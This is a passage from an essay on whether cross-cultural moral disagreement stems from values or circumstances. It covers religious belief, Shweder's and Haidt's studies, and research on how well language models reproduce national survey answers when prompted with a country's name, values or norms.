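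Fraser and Hauser prefer a study of a related distinction, by Linda Abarbanell and Hauser (2010). Most people think it is worse to cause harm by acting than to allow the same harm by doing nothing. Rural Mayans in Chiapas, Mexico, didn't make this distinction, although Mayans in a nearby town and Western internet users did. Fraser and Hauser are right that this is a disagreement about a principle, not just about how strongly to condemn something. But the townspeople's answers suggest that the difference is related to village life. In a small village where people depend on each other, they may expect more help from each other, so failing to help could break an unspoken commitment that strangers in a town don't have. Asking villagers and townspeople to judge cases set in the same village would help show whether that is the reason.

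### Would reflection or better information close the gap?

Fitzpatrick has a more general reply to Doris and Plakias, which applies even if the participants agreed about all the facts. He draws on a theory by the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich that children automatically absorb the norms of the people around them. When they later see someone break one, they feel that the act is wrong without reasoning about it, and often can't say why. Most people rarely examine these reactions. So the students who read about the riot may have agreed on the facts without ever checking their moral feelings against those facts.

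Realists like Boyd expect agreement only from people who have worked through their moral views. They usually mean by reflective equilibrium, in which someone adjusts her judgments about cases, her general principles and her other beliefs until they all fit together. Fitzpatrick argues that the studies can't show that the students would still disagree if they tried this, though he doesn't predict that they would agree.

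Stich thinks people from different cultures would probably still disagree. They start from different judgments, and he expects reflection mostly to make each person's initial judgments more consistent. Fitzpatrick replies that real coherence requires a person's moral views to fit everything she knows about psychology and society, and that experience of other people's lives may also change her mind. He concludes that nobody is in a position to say who is right. He also concedes that people are bad at this kind of reflection and tend to look for arguments that support what they already think.

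Fitzpatrick's reply matters more to the debate about realism than to the interpretation of surveys. Respondents to the World Values Survey rarely seek reflective equilibrium. If their answers come from norms they absorbed as children and now value for their own sake, more facts probably won't change those answers much. The gap might close after years of reflection, but information alone couldn't close it.

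Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, argues that factual mistakes seldom explain moral disagreement. One reason is that claims that sound factual can really be moral claims. Racists have often called their victims less than human, and this can be a moral judgment rather than a biological one. The twelfth-century abbot Peter the Venerable, for example, doubted that Jews were human because they denied the son of God. He was right about what they believed, but he was wrong to think less of them for it, and more information about Jews would not have corrected that error.

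Smyth's other reason is that people often reach a moral judgment by gut feeling and find a factual justification afterwards. Supporters of the death penalty say it deters murderers, which opponents deny. Smyth asks readers whether they would switch sides if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. He expects most wouldn't, because many supporters' real aim is for murderers to get what they deserve.

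To show how much this could matter, Smyth supposes that gut feelings explain 75% of moral judgments and factual beliefs explain the other 25%. If two people disagree, the chance that factual beliefs explain both judgments is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, and the chance that gut feelings explain both is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. In the remaining 38% of cases, gut feelings explain one judgment and factual beliefs explain the other.

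The 75% is an assumption, although Smyth considers it conservative. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose theory he uses, thinks that intuition produces the great majority of moral judgments. The calculation also treats the two people's judgments as independent, which is a bigger problem. If both people rely on factual beliefs for the same quarter of topics, those beliefs could explain up to 25% of disagreements instead of 6%.

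Wainryb's results suggest that facts change people's views on some topics more than on others. Most parents who spank their children want to teach them something, so evidence that it doesn't work gives them a reason to stop. Someone who supports the death penalty as retribution has no such reason to give it up. We can't tell from the benchmark questions alone which case each one resembles, but whether employers should put citizens first when jobs are scarce is probably more like spanking, and whether homosexuality is justifiable may be more like the death penalty for many respondents.

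### What a decisive test would hold fixed

A better experiment would describe one case to people in two countries and vary the facts that might explain their disagreement. To study honour, researchers could describe a man whose colleague insults him and ask whether he would be justified in hitting the colleague. Some participants, chosen at random, would read that he will lose most of his customers if he walks away. The others would read that nobody else will hear of the insult and that the two men will never meet again. The invented figures below show two possible results. They give the percentage of people in countries A and B who say that hitting the colleague is justified.

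| What the story says | Gap due to consequences (A, B) | Gap due to honour itself (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about consequences | 60%, 20% | 60%, 20% |
| Walking away would cost him customers | 65%, 55% | 65%, 25% |
| Nobody else will ever hear of it | 20%, 15% | 55%, 15% |

The ordinary question produces the same 40-point gap whether people in A are mainly thinking of the consequences or care about honour for its own sake. Once the story specifies the consequences, the gap nearly disappears in the first case but stays at 40 points in the second, even when nobody will ever know.

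The researchers would also have to check that participants believed the story, and ask for probabilities instead of just yes-or-no answers. Before writing the story, they would need to interview people in each country about what the insult means and what a man admits by ignoring it, as Sperber recommends for studies of intentions. They would also need samples of the general population, not just students.

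Ensuring that participants reason well is harder than giving them the same facts. They could hear the other side's reasons and answer again a week later, which would at least show whether the gap remains after some reflection. But philosophers disagree about what counts as an error in reasoning. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes that some consider emotion a distortion, while others consider it a way of noticing what matters. The entry suggests that until philosophers settle such questions, confident estimates of how much moral disagreement is fundamental may be premature.

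Some beliefs are also much harder to vary hypothetically than others. Most people can imagine that nobody will hear about an insult, but a devout man may be unable to imagine that there is no God, or to say how he would judge abortion if he believed that.

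## Is religious belief a value or a circumstance?

Asking people to suppose that one of their beliefs is false often fails when the belief is religious, though the method would be most useful there. Palikot and colleagues found that countries differ more on religion than on any other topic except sexuality. Religion also bears on at least four of the ten questions behind the cultural map: the importance of God, abortion, homosexuality and the qualities children should learn.

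A metaphysical belief, such as a belief about God, the soul or the afterlife, counts as a circumstance. For example, a model can take into account that a woman thinks her dead husband watches over her, but her wish to be faithful to him may be a fundamental value. Most religious answers to surveys probably combine a belief with a value, and researchers have rarely measured how much each contributes.

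### Religious people and models' answers

In Europe, religious people agree with language models less than other people do. When Wightman and colleagues compared ten models with respondents to the European Social Survey, Muslims had the lowest average agreement of any social group, 0.035 below the average for all respondents on a scale from 0 to 1. Protestants agreed with the models more than Muslims, Eastern Orthodox Christians or Roman Catholics did. Wightman and colleagues suggest that traditional opinions may explain the low scores, because some of the questions were about gender equality and same-sex couples. If so, the scores reflect what religious people think about those issues and are weak evidence of how much they care about God.

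Models can nevertheless forecast religious answers fairly well. Wedgwood and colleagues asked four models how someone from a particular country would answer, and compared the forecasts with the models' default answers in English. Religion was the easiest topic for all four. GPT-5.4's forecasts on religion were closer to the real answers than its default answers were, by 0.384 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was 0.360 for Qwen3-235B and 0.266 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On questions about redistribution and the role of the state, GPT-5.4's gain was only 0.165. Questions about belief in God and the importance of God had some of the largest gains.

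A model can therefore predict that most Jordanians will call God very important. But that doesn't settle whether, when advising a Jordanian, it should treat God's commands as facts, as something the user believes, or as something most Jordanians believe.

### The widow who eats fish

The best-known evidence on religious belief and moral judgment comes from *Culture and moral development*, a 1987 study by the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues Mahapatra and Miller. The study compared people in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in eastern India, with people in Hyde Park, a secular neighbourhood around the University of Chicago. Shweder's team wrote 39 very short stories in which someone breaks a rule of one place or the other, and conducted 600 interviews with adults and with children as young as five. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt describes the study in *The Righteous Mind*.

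Both groups condemned some acts that obviously hurt people, but the Indians also condemned many acts that the Americans accepted, such as a widow eating fish. They said that these acts would be wrong anywhere and that changing the rules would not make them right. Shweder concluded that people in Bhubaneswar regarded hardly any of their rules as mere conventions. The Americans were just as sure that a widow should eat whatever she likes and that a country that stopped her would be wrong.

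The psychologist Elliot Turiel thinks that morality everywhere concerns harm, rights and justice. He replied, with Killen and Helwig, that the story about the widow meant different things to the Indians and the Americans. Hindus in the region believed that fish is a "hot" food that increases sexual desire. They thought a widow who ate it would be more likely to sleep with someone, which would offend her husband's spirit and prevent her from being reborn at a higher level. The Indians therefore saw two victims, the husband and the widow, while the Americans saw none. If Turiel is right, both groups object to hurting people and differ only in their beliefs about what hurts them.

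Turiel's reply explains a good deal, but the beliefs he lists aren't enough to condemn the widow. Whether fish increases desire and whether a dead man's spirit takes offence are both factual questions, though only the first can be tested. Whether the dead man's feelings should limit what a living woman does is a moral question. An American might accept that the spirit exists and is upset, and still say that the widow may sleep with whomever she likes, just as he would say of a divorced woman with a jealous ex-husband. Researchers could test this by asking Americans to judge the widow while supposing that her husband's spirit is watching. They could also ask people in Bhubaneswar whether a widower owes his dead wife the same restraint.

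Haidt agreed with Turiel that the study lacked an important control, because Shweder's team hadn't asked people whether they thought anyone was harmed. But he suspected Shweder was right, and set out to run the missing test.

### Offensive acts that hurt nobody

*Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) reports interviews with 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, prosperous Porto Alegre in the south and poorer Recife in the north-east. Half the adults in each city were university students, and the other half were poorer and less educated.

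The researchers wrote five stories about private acts that most people would find disgusting or disrespectful. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, but doesn't. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. Only the adults heard the fifth story, in which a man has sex with a dead chicken and then cooks and eats it.

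After each story, the interviewers asked whether the act hurt anyone and whether it would bother the participant to see it. They also described one country where people often do it and one where they never do, and asked whether one of these customs was bad. Participants who said yes were treating the act as wrong everywhere, not just as a breach of local convention. The table gives the adults' average percentages over the five stories.

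| Adults | Said the act might hurt someone | Called it wrong everywhere | Called it wrong everywhere, counting only acts they found harmless but upsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, students | 28% | 14% | 10% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 34% | 63% | 60% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 35% | 29% | 28% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 51% | 64% | 79% |
| Recife, students | 41% | 26% | 33% |
| Recife, poorer | 40% | 70% | 76% |

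In all three cities, poorer adults mostly judged the acts wrong everywhere, even when they had said that nobody was hurt (last column). This suggests that they did not condemn the acts only because they saw a victim. The percentages are low for the students in Philadelphia. Class also mattered more than country. Poorer adults in Philadelphia answered much more like poorer Brazilians than like students at the nearby university.

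The results are strong evidence that people can condemn an act without seeing a victim, but they don't show that religious beliefs played no part. The interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, but not whether God forbids the act or whether it stains the soul. A man who believes God forbids incest can truthfully say that the brother and sister hurt nobody. Nearly all the Brazilians were Catholic and most of the poorer Philadelphians were Baptist, while the Philadelphia students were evenly divided among Jews, Protestants and Catholics. Differences in metaphysical belief could therefore explain some of the results, even for acts that participants called harmless.

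In his dissertation on the same interviews, *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture*, Haidt (1992) looked more closely at the victims people named. Adults and children combined named a victim in 38% of cases. Some of these answers fit Turiel's theory well. People who think the dead watch over the living could sincerely say the broken promise hurt the mother. Other victims sounded improvised. One participant said the woman with the flag might be harmed because the flag could clog her sink.

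Haidt also found that whether it would bother people to see an act was a better predictor of their condemning it than whether they thought it hurt anyone. He suggests that people often condemn an act first and look for a victim afterwards. Some people who say that an act harms the soul may be doing the same, in which case their belief comes partly from their disapproval.

### Do believers see harm that others miss?

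The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein think Haidt was too quick to call such acts harmless. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a blog post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they argue that everyone judges acts by how closely they resemble a typical case of harm, in which one person deliberately makes another suffer. People disagree because they see harm in different places. Someone who believes in hell may think that gay marriage leads to eternal torment, while someone who doesn't will see only the harm to couples whom a ban would keep apart. Gray and Schein mention a Southern Baptist preacher who thanked them for recognising that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they considered it harmful.

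They also report that ratings of how harmful and how impure an act is correlate at .87, so one rating accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the other. Across three studies in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, Schein, Ritter and Gray found that perceived harm helped explain why people condemned disgusting acts. In many cases, disgust no longer predicted condemnation once the researchers accounted for perceived harm.

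These results fit the idea that believers and non-believers share a concern about harm, but they also fit Haidt's idea that people condemn an act first and see harm in it afterward. If disapproval makes an act look harmful, ratings of harm will predict condemnation very well even if perceived harm doesn't cause it. Schein and Gray accept that this happens. Their paper *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2017) describes a loop in which acts that seem harmful come to seem wrong, and vice versa. If so, the correlation can't show how much of the disagreement began with beliefs.

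Other psychologists doubt that every moral judgment is based on harm. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) objected to an earlier version of the theory because it seemed to imply that people find an act morally offensive only if they think someone suffers from it. SPSP's *Volkswagen Moral Psychology*, a reply on the same blog, asks whether reducing so many moral concerns to harm is too good to be true.

The answer depends largely on what counts as harm. A believer who opposes an act because it leads to hell has a concern any atheist can understand. But another believer may think the act degrades the soul even if the soul never suffers. Calling that degradation "harm" makes it sound like the atheist's concern, although she may not care about degradation without suffering. Researchers could ask believers whether the act would still be wrong if God forgave everyone and nobody went to hell. Those who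 said yes would be objecting to something other than the punishment.

### Faith as a commitment

Believing in God is different from caring about God. One woman may be sure that God exists but rarely think about it, while another plans her week around prayer. The World Values Survey asks respondents to rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10, so the answers combine belief with priority.

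An example with invented figures shows how much of a gap could come from each. In country A, 95% of people believe in God, and these believers rate God's importance at 9 on average. In country B, 40% believe, and their average rating is 6. Non-believers in both countries average 1.5. The overall averages are 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 8.6 in country A and 0.40 × 6 + 0.60 × 1.5 = 3.3 in country B. If 95% of people in country B believed too, and the new believers answered like the existing ones, its average would rise to 5.8. The gap would shrink by nearly half, from 5.3 points to 2.8.

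The remaining gap could come from a difference in commitment, which is closer to a difference in values, or from different beliefs about God. People who believe in a God who answers prayers and judges the dead have more reason to take God into account than people who believe in one who started the universe and left it alone. Researchers would have to survey people about what kind of God they believe in before attributing the rest of the gap to values.

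Religious practice can also give people a place in their community. Shweder, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Status competition, rural Indian style* (2006), said that many widows in rural India compete over who is purest. They refuse fish and eggs. Some also won't enter the house of anyone who has eaten meat, which a belief about fish and sexual desire doesn't explain.

Suppose such a widow stopped believing that fish is a hot food. She might start eating it. She might also keep refusing it, either out of convention, because her neighbours would think less of her, or because being an austere and faithful widow is part of who she is. In the last case, her refusal expresses a value that doesn't depend on the belief. Similarly, some Jews who don't believe in God still fast on Yom Kippur out of loyalty to their family and people.

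People may also use religious beliefs differently from ordinary factual ones. In *Understanding mortality and the life of the ancestors*, Astuti and Harris interviewed people in rural Madagascar about what happens to the body and mind after death. Some first heard a story about a corpse, and others a story about the customs surrounding ancestors. Participants aged eight and over said that death ends most bodily and mental processes, but those who heard the ancestor story were more likely to say that parts of the mind survive. *What happens after death* describes adults in Madagascar who say that the spirit continues to exist, but who speak of death as final when they handle a relative's body.

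People can sincerely hold a religious belief without acting on it in every situation. A man may talk to his late wife at her grave and cancel her phone contract the same afternoon. But the statement "people here believe that the dead can hear them" would mislead a model that applied the belief to every request. The belief might be relevant when he plans her funeral but not when he sells her car.

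### Obeying God

Someone who avoids an act because God forbids it may do so for either of two reasons. He may trust God to know what is good for people, as a patient trusts a doctor. God's command is then evidence about the act's consequences, and he could have the same fundamental values as an atheist. Or he may think that people owe their creator obedience whatever the consequences, in which case obeying God is one of his fundamental values. Some philosophers go further and hold that God's commands make acts right or wrong, a view called divine command theory.

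An atheist could also accept that she would owe God obedience if God existed. Her disagreement with the believer would then be only about whether God exists. If she says she would refuse to obey even a God she knew to be real, they disagree about values as well. A survey could ask non-believers whether they would obey a God they knew to be real, though it is hard to know how seriously people take a situation they consider impossible.

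Believers often disagree about how far they should obey God. In the Bible, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son, and Abraham prepares to do it. The philosopher Immanuel Kant thought Abraham should have replied that he was certain he ought not to kill his son, but not certain that the voice was God's. On Kant's view, a moral conviction can be a reason to doubt that a command comes from God.

Psychologists have found that people's own opinions affect what they think God wants. In *Believers' Estimates of God's Beliefs Are More Egocentric than Estimates of Other People's Beliefs* (2009), Nicholas Epley and colleagues asked religious Americans what they thought about issues such as abortion, and what they believed God and other people thought. Participants' own views were closer to those they attributed to God than to those they attributed to other people. This could simply be because they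 had adopted God's views as they understood them.

To test the opposite direction, Epley and colleagues tried to change participants' opinions. Participants read arguments about affirmative action in one experiment and wrote and delivered a speech about the death penalty in another. When their own opinions shifted, their estimates of God's opinion shifted in a similar way, even though the experiments gave them no new information about God. Their estimates of other people's opinions shifted less consistently.

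So when someone says that she opposes the death penalty because God does, the value may have come before the belief. In that case, a researcher who treated her belief as the cause would mistake a difference in values for a difference in circumstances. But the participants were American, and believers disagree about most of the issues studied. People probably have less freedom to attribute their own opinions to God when a text or a body of scholars has settled the rule. Few Muslims, for example, avoid pork because they already disliked it and then attributed that view to God.

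### Three ways to tell a model about a religious belief

Suppose an observant Muslim needs a £10,000 car to get to work. A bank offers her a three-year loan at 7% a year, on which she would repay about £11,116 in all. An Islamic bank offers to buy the car and sell it to her for £11,500, payable in instalments over the same period, an arrangement called murabaha. The Quran forbids *riba*, which most Muslim scholars take to include the interest on bank loans, although some permit certain kinds. She asks a chatbot which offer to accept.

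A model with no information about religion would probably recommend the loan, because it is £384 cheaper. A developer or a user could tell the model about the religious rule in three ways.

| Information given to the model | What the model asserts | What it assumes | What it merely respects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "God forbids this" | God exists and forbids interest | The rule applies to everyone | Nothing, since it treats the belief as true |
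| "This user believes God forbids it" | She holds this belief | Helping her live by it is good advice | Her belief |
| "Most people here believe it" | A majority hold this belief | She is one of them, or their opinion affects her | The majority's belief |

If the model treats "God forbids this" as a fact, it will tell her to refuse the loan because interest is a sin, and it would have to tell a Christian or an atheist who asked about the same loan the same thing. Many non-believers would object that the model is presenting a false or unestablished claim as fact. A Muslim who follows a more permissive scholar could also object, because the model would be telling her that her scholar is wrong, and one who agrees with the ruling may think that a chatbot should not issue it.

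Religious beliefs from different countries can also contradict each other in a way that facts about living conditions don't. Incomes can be high in Norway and low in Egypt, but "God forbids interest" and "God allows interest" can't both be true. A developer who supplied each country's main religious beliefs to a model as facts would either give it contradictory information or have it tell users that God's rules differ by country.

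If the model learns instead that "this user believes God forbids it", it can recommend the Islamic bank without taking a position on God. It might add that the sale avoids a loan at interest but costs £384 more, and that she should check whether a scholar she trusts approves of the contract. If she asks whether a late-payment fee would also be forbidden, the model can describe what scholars have said. Those are facts about Islamic law, which a non-believer can report as accurately as a believer.

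A believer might still complain that this treats God's command as a personal preference, like wanting a red car. A non-believer might complain that the model is helping her waste £384. If she thought signing a loan agreement caused cancer, a good adviser would correct her. The usual reply is that evidence can settle whether loan agreements cause cancer but not whether God forbids interest, and that the decision is about her own money. That reply wouldn't cover a father who wants help keeping his daughter out of school because he believes God forbids her to study. The model could acknowledge his belief and still refuse to help, because keeping her out of school would harm her.

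The model also can't infer from her beliefs how much she would give up for them. If the Islamic bank charged £15,000, one believer would pay, another would take the loan and hope for forgiveness, and a third would go without a car, even if all three agreed about what God forbids. The difference might come partly from their beliefs about how God treats people in need and partly from how much obedience matters to them. A model would need separate information about how much obedience matters to each person.

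The easiest thing to learn from a survey is whether most people in a country hold a belief. That could help the model predict that her relatives will disapprove of the loan, or that Islamic banks are likely to have branches nearby. It is a weaker guide to her own belief, especially once she has asked about a loan. Suppose that 80% of people in her country think God forbids interest, and that 10% of them would ask a chatbot about an ordinary loan, compared with 50% of everyone else. Believers who ask would make up 8% of the population and other people who ask would make up 10%, so only 8 in 18 of those asking, or 44%, would hold the majority's belief.

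Believers could object that a majority doesn't decide what God wants, and members of a religious minority could object that the majority's God isn't theirs. A non-believer who moved to the city to get away from her neighbours' religion might not want a chatbot to apply it to her car loan. Apparent agreement may also hide dissent. Wainryb (2005), in *Moral Development in Culture*, describes research with the Druze, a traditional religious community in Israel. Women and girls said that a wife or daughter should give in when her husband or father objected to her choices. But most also called such demands unfair, and they mentioned that a woman who refused might face divorce, violence or being thrown out of the house.

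Wainryb makes a similar point about Bhubaneswar. Shweder and Menon found that Hindu women there complained loudly, dragged their feet and withheld advice when they were unhappy at home. They concluded that the women still upheld the moral order and were just expressing displeasure within it. Wainryb thinks this plays down real opposition. The women's behaviour fits both readings, and a survey that found most of them in favour of the rules wouldn't show which is right.

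A model that had data only on what most people in the country believe could describe both offers, give their prices, and ask her whether she wants to avoid interest.

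## Do models need a country's facts, or only its name, to answer like its people?

Naming a country is usually enough to move a model's answers towards those of the country's people, though the model often exaggerates some differences and misses others. Adding details about individual respondents hasn't reliably improved the match. Descriptions of people's values or of local norms have helped more, but they come close to giving the model the answers.

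These results don't show whether national gaps come from values or circumstances, because a model associates the name "Russia" with what Russians care about, how they live and what they believe. To separate these, researchers would need to give a model a country's facts without its name.

### Asking how a Russian would answer

In country prompting, a researcher names a country and asks the model to answer as, for or about its people. Durmus and colleagues did this for six countries by adding the question "How would someone from [country] respond to this question?" The model's answers became most similar to those of people in the named country.

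The model's answers to particular questions could still be badly wrong. By default, it gave a probability of 0.8% to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When the researchers asked how a Russian would answer, the probability rose to 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians had said so in the survey. The error therefore went from about 30 points too low to about 43 points too high. The model also gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, while 42.1% of Russians chose that answer.

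The model's written explanation mentioned traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. Americans condemned such sex about as often as Russians did, so there was no gap for this plausible-sounding explanation to account for. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned superficial associations because it had little training data about some countries.

Tao and colleagues told five GPT models that they were an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. For the three newest models, this brought the answers closer to those of real people there for 71% to 81% of countries, depending on the model. On the cultural map, GPT-4o's average distance from a country fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

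For other countries, the name made the match worse. GPT-4o's default answers were only 0.20 from Finland's position, but its answers as a Finn were 2.43 away. Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland had similar results. This may partly be because the default was already so close to these countries that almost any change would have increased the distance. But the match also worsened for Taiwan, where the default answers were already 2.40 away and the distance grew to 3.94 once the researchers named it.

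### Four ways to mention a country

Researchers can mention a country without asking the model to play one of its people. Wedgwood and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They asked 101 questions from the World Values Survey for 13 language-country pairs: Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco; English for Britain, Kenya and the United States; Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico; French for Canada; Hindi for India; Russian for Russia; and Chinese for China.

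One prompt contained only the question, in the local language. Another began "I am from" and the country's name, as a user might mention in passing. The other two told the model to answer as if it were from the country, or asked how it thought someone from there would answer. The researchers scored each answer by

gain = distance of the default English answer from the survey − distance of the new answer from the survey,

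where distances run from 0 to 1. A negative gain means that the prompt moved the model away from the country's people.

| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | Answer as if from there | Predict someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

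Asking a model to predict how a country's people would answer worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three prompts that named a country did about equally well. A model asked to play a Jordanian may still partly give its own default opinion, whereas predicting Jordanians' answers is a factual task. A user who says "I am from Jordan" hasn't asked for a Jordanian's opinion, so if that prompt improves the match only slightly, the model hasn't necessarily failed.

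The gains look small because the starting distances were only between 0.31 and 0.37. GPT-5.4's predictions reduced its distance from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth. Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable, because each model gave a single answer to represent a population whose answers vary. If a quarter of people choose each of four options on a scale, even the best single answer is 0.33 away from theirs on average. Gemini's slightly higher score is less reliable than GPT-5.4's, because Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

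The countries that gained most from country prompting included Jordan, Egypt, India and China, whose people differ most visibly from the models' defaults. The gains for Britain, Canada and the United States were small, and Qwen's predictions for all three were worse than its default answers. But *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared 59 countries and found that models matched the people of richer and more technologically advanced countries more closely. Jordan can therefore gain more than Britain and still end up with a worse match.

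Training a model mainly for one language was not enough to improve its predictions. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested Jais, a small model built for Arabic, on the three Arab countries. Its predictions were slightly worse than the default answers (−0.022), while the four larger models improved on them by 0.036 to 0.121.

### Are trust and democracy harder because conditions change?

Country prompting helped most with religion, and also worked well for gender roles and for work and material security, though the order varied between models. It helped least with trust in institutions and with democracy. Qwen's predictions on both topics were slightly worse than its default answers. GPT-5.4 overestimated Indians' trust in institutions by a wide margin and failed to predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported.

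This pattern might reflect a difference between values and circumstances. How important God is to Jordanians changes slowly, but whether people think an election was fair depends on how officials ran it. A model could have a good general picture of a country's religion without knowing what its courts or last election were like. Wedgwood and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that questions about institutions require more detailed knowledge.

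Other results fit this explanation less well. The questions with the largest gains included freedom versus security, the environment versus growth, and worries about war and terrorism, all of which depend on present conditions. And in a study of 30 countries, nearly all European, the questions a model answered best included those about trust in the police, parliament and the legal system. However, that study measured whether the model put countries in the right order, which a model can do without matching their actual answers, while Wedgwood and colleagues measured the distance from each country's answers.

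Europe may also be an easier case. People there tend to trust institutions more in countries with a reputation for honest government, so a model could rank the countries roughly correctly from reputation alone. Reputation is a poorer guide to China, where respondents report high trust in a government that outsiders often criticise. Some respondents may also be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they distrust the authorities. If models rely on reputation, a topic gets harder the more people's answers differ from what others write about their country, and that could happen with values as well as circumstances.

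### A name or a fuller profile

The European study is Wang's *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026). Silicon sampling means using a model to simulate survey respondents. Wang took 685 real respondents from each of the 30 countries in the European Social Survey, described each one to a model, and had the model answer 42 questions as that person. For each question, Wang correlated the countries' average simulated answers with their real averages. The table gives the median correlation across the questions for Qwen 2.5-7B and, for comparison, for two predictions made without a language model.

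| Basis of the prediction | Median correlation with real country averages |
|---|---|
| Respondent's gender, age and year of birth | −0.03 |
| The same, plus the country's name | 0.52 |
| The country's name alone | 0.52 |
| Profile of 20 characteristics, including the country | 0.44 |
| No model: average of neighbouring countries | 0.55 |
| No model: region and national income per head | 0.62 |

Adding education, work, household income or political views to the profile did not consistently improve the match, and some of these details made it worse. Household income even reduced accuracy on questions about income, possibly because the survey records income only as a rank within the country.

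These details described individuals and didn't include how rich, safe or well governed their country was. So the result doesn't show that a country's facts are useless once a model has its name. It is consistent with the earlier finding from the European Social Survey that different mixes of graduates, pensioners and other groups explain little of the gap between countries. The last row of the table suggests that national income is informative, though it may predict people's answers because it shaped their values long ago.

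Wang also ran the simulation with the wrong country name in every respondent's profile. On questions where a higher number meant more of what the question asked about, the simulated answers' median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. The model was therefore using the name. But a wrong name wasn't enough to make it answer like people from the named country, since its answers matched the named countries hardly any better than the respondents' real countries. The rest of the profile still contained clues to the real country. A simple program could identify the country from a profile without the name 28.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance.

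The answer format mattered as much as the country's name. Most prompts gave the scale only as numbers, such as 1 to 5, without saying what the ends meant. On questions where low numbers meant agreement, the model often ranked the countries backwards, with a correlation of −0.82 on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. In a further test on 22 questions, Wang described the ends of the scale in words. The country's name then improved the ranking on eight of the ten reversed questions in the main comparison, whereas with bare numbers it had mostly made such rankings worse. With numbers alone, researchers could have attributed the errors to false information about these countries, when the main cause was misinterpretation of the scale.

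Wang tested two small models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, with all prompts in English, and the survey covers few countries outside Europe. Larger models don't always do better. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared models with survey results from the 27 European Union countries. Claude's country averages had correlations of 0.63 to 0.70 with the survey's averages on three indices, but on one of those indices the correlations for GPT and Grok were only about 0.19.

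### What models know about everyday norms

If a country's name works by activating what a model has learned about that country, its usefulness depends on how accurate that knowledge is. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested the accuracy of models' knowledge of social norms in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as flirting, talking and reading a newspaper, were in each of ten situations. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating.

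All four models made societies look too similar. The spread of their estimates across societies was between 43% and 49% of the real spread. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between estimated and real ratings across societies averaged between .23 and .33. A model could correctly estimate that people everywhere consider talking more appropriate than shouting, but still be poor at identifying where people object most to talking in a library.

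The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. They generally did better on behaviour that respondents considered vulgar, even after accounting for how much societies differed. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about such differences. To explain the survey results, Wang similarly proposes that a model reproduces what people say publicly about a country better than what its residents say about themselves. Neither study tested this against the training data, but it would explain why country prompting works so well for religion.

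Asking the questions in the local language improved the estimates a little. Algeria and Saudi Arabia made a useful test because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models recovered the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

Country prompting can exaggerate a difference, as it did with Russian views on sex, or shrink one, as it did with everyday norms. Shrinking may be more common. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) had six small models answer as people from 14 countries and measured how much the answers differed between people from different countries. Real respondents scored 37.9 on this measure, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2.

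### Replacing the name with values or norms

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, described people's values to a model instead of relying on what it associates with their country. They turned real respondents' answers to the ten questions behind the cultural map into sentences beginning with "You". To simulate Moldova, for example, they drew respondents from the Moldovan survey, had a model answer 35 other questions as each of them, and averaged the answers.

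The researchers tested twelve models on ten countries, most of them at the edges of the map. Prompts with a value persona usually gave more accurate averages than prompts that named the country, and the improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana that are poorly represented in training data. Adding nationality helped a great deal when the prompt described only age, education and similar characteristics, but much less when it already contained a value persona.

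The personas covered happiness, trust and petition-signing as well as values. Those three depend heavily on circumstances, so the personas' success doesn't show that a country's name mostly stands for its people's values. Many of the 35 test questions also closely resembled the original ten. For example, answers about happiness are a good guide to answers about life satisfaction. The same is true of the importance of God and the importance of religion, and of signing petitions and joining boycotts. The personas may have worked mainly because people give similar answers to similar questions, whatever their reasons.

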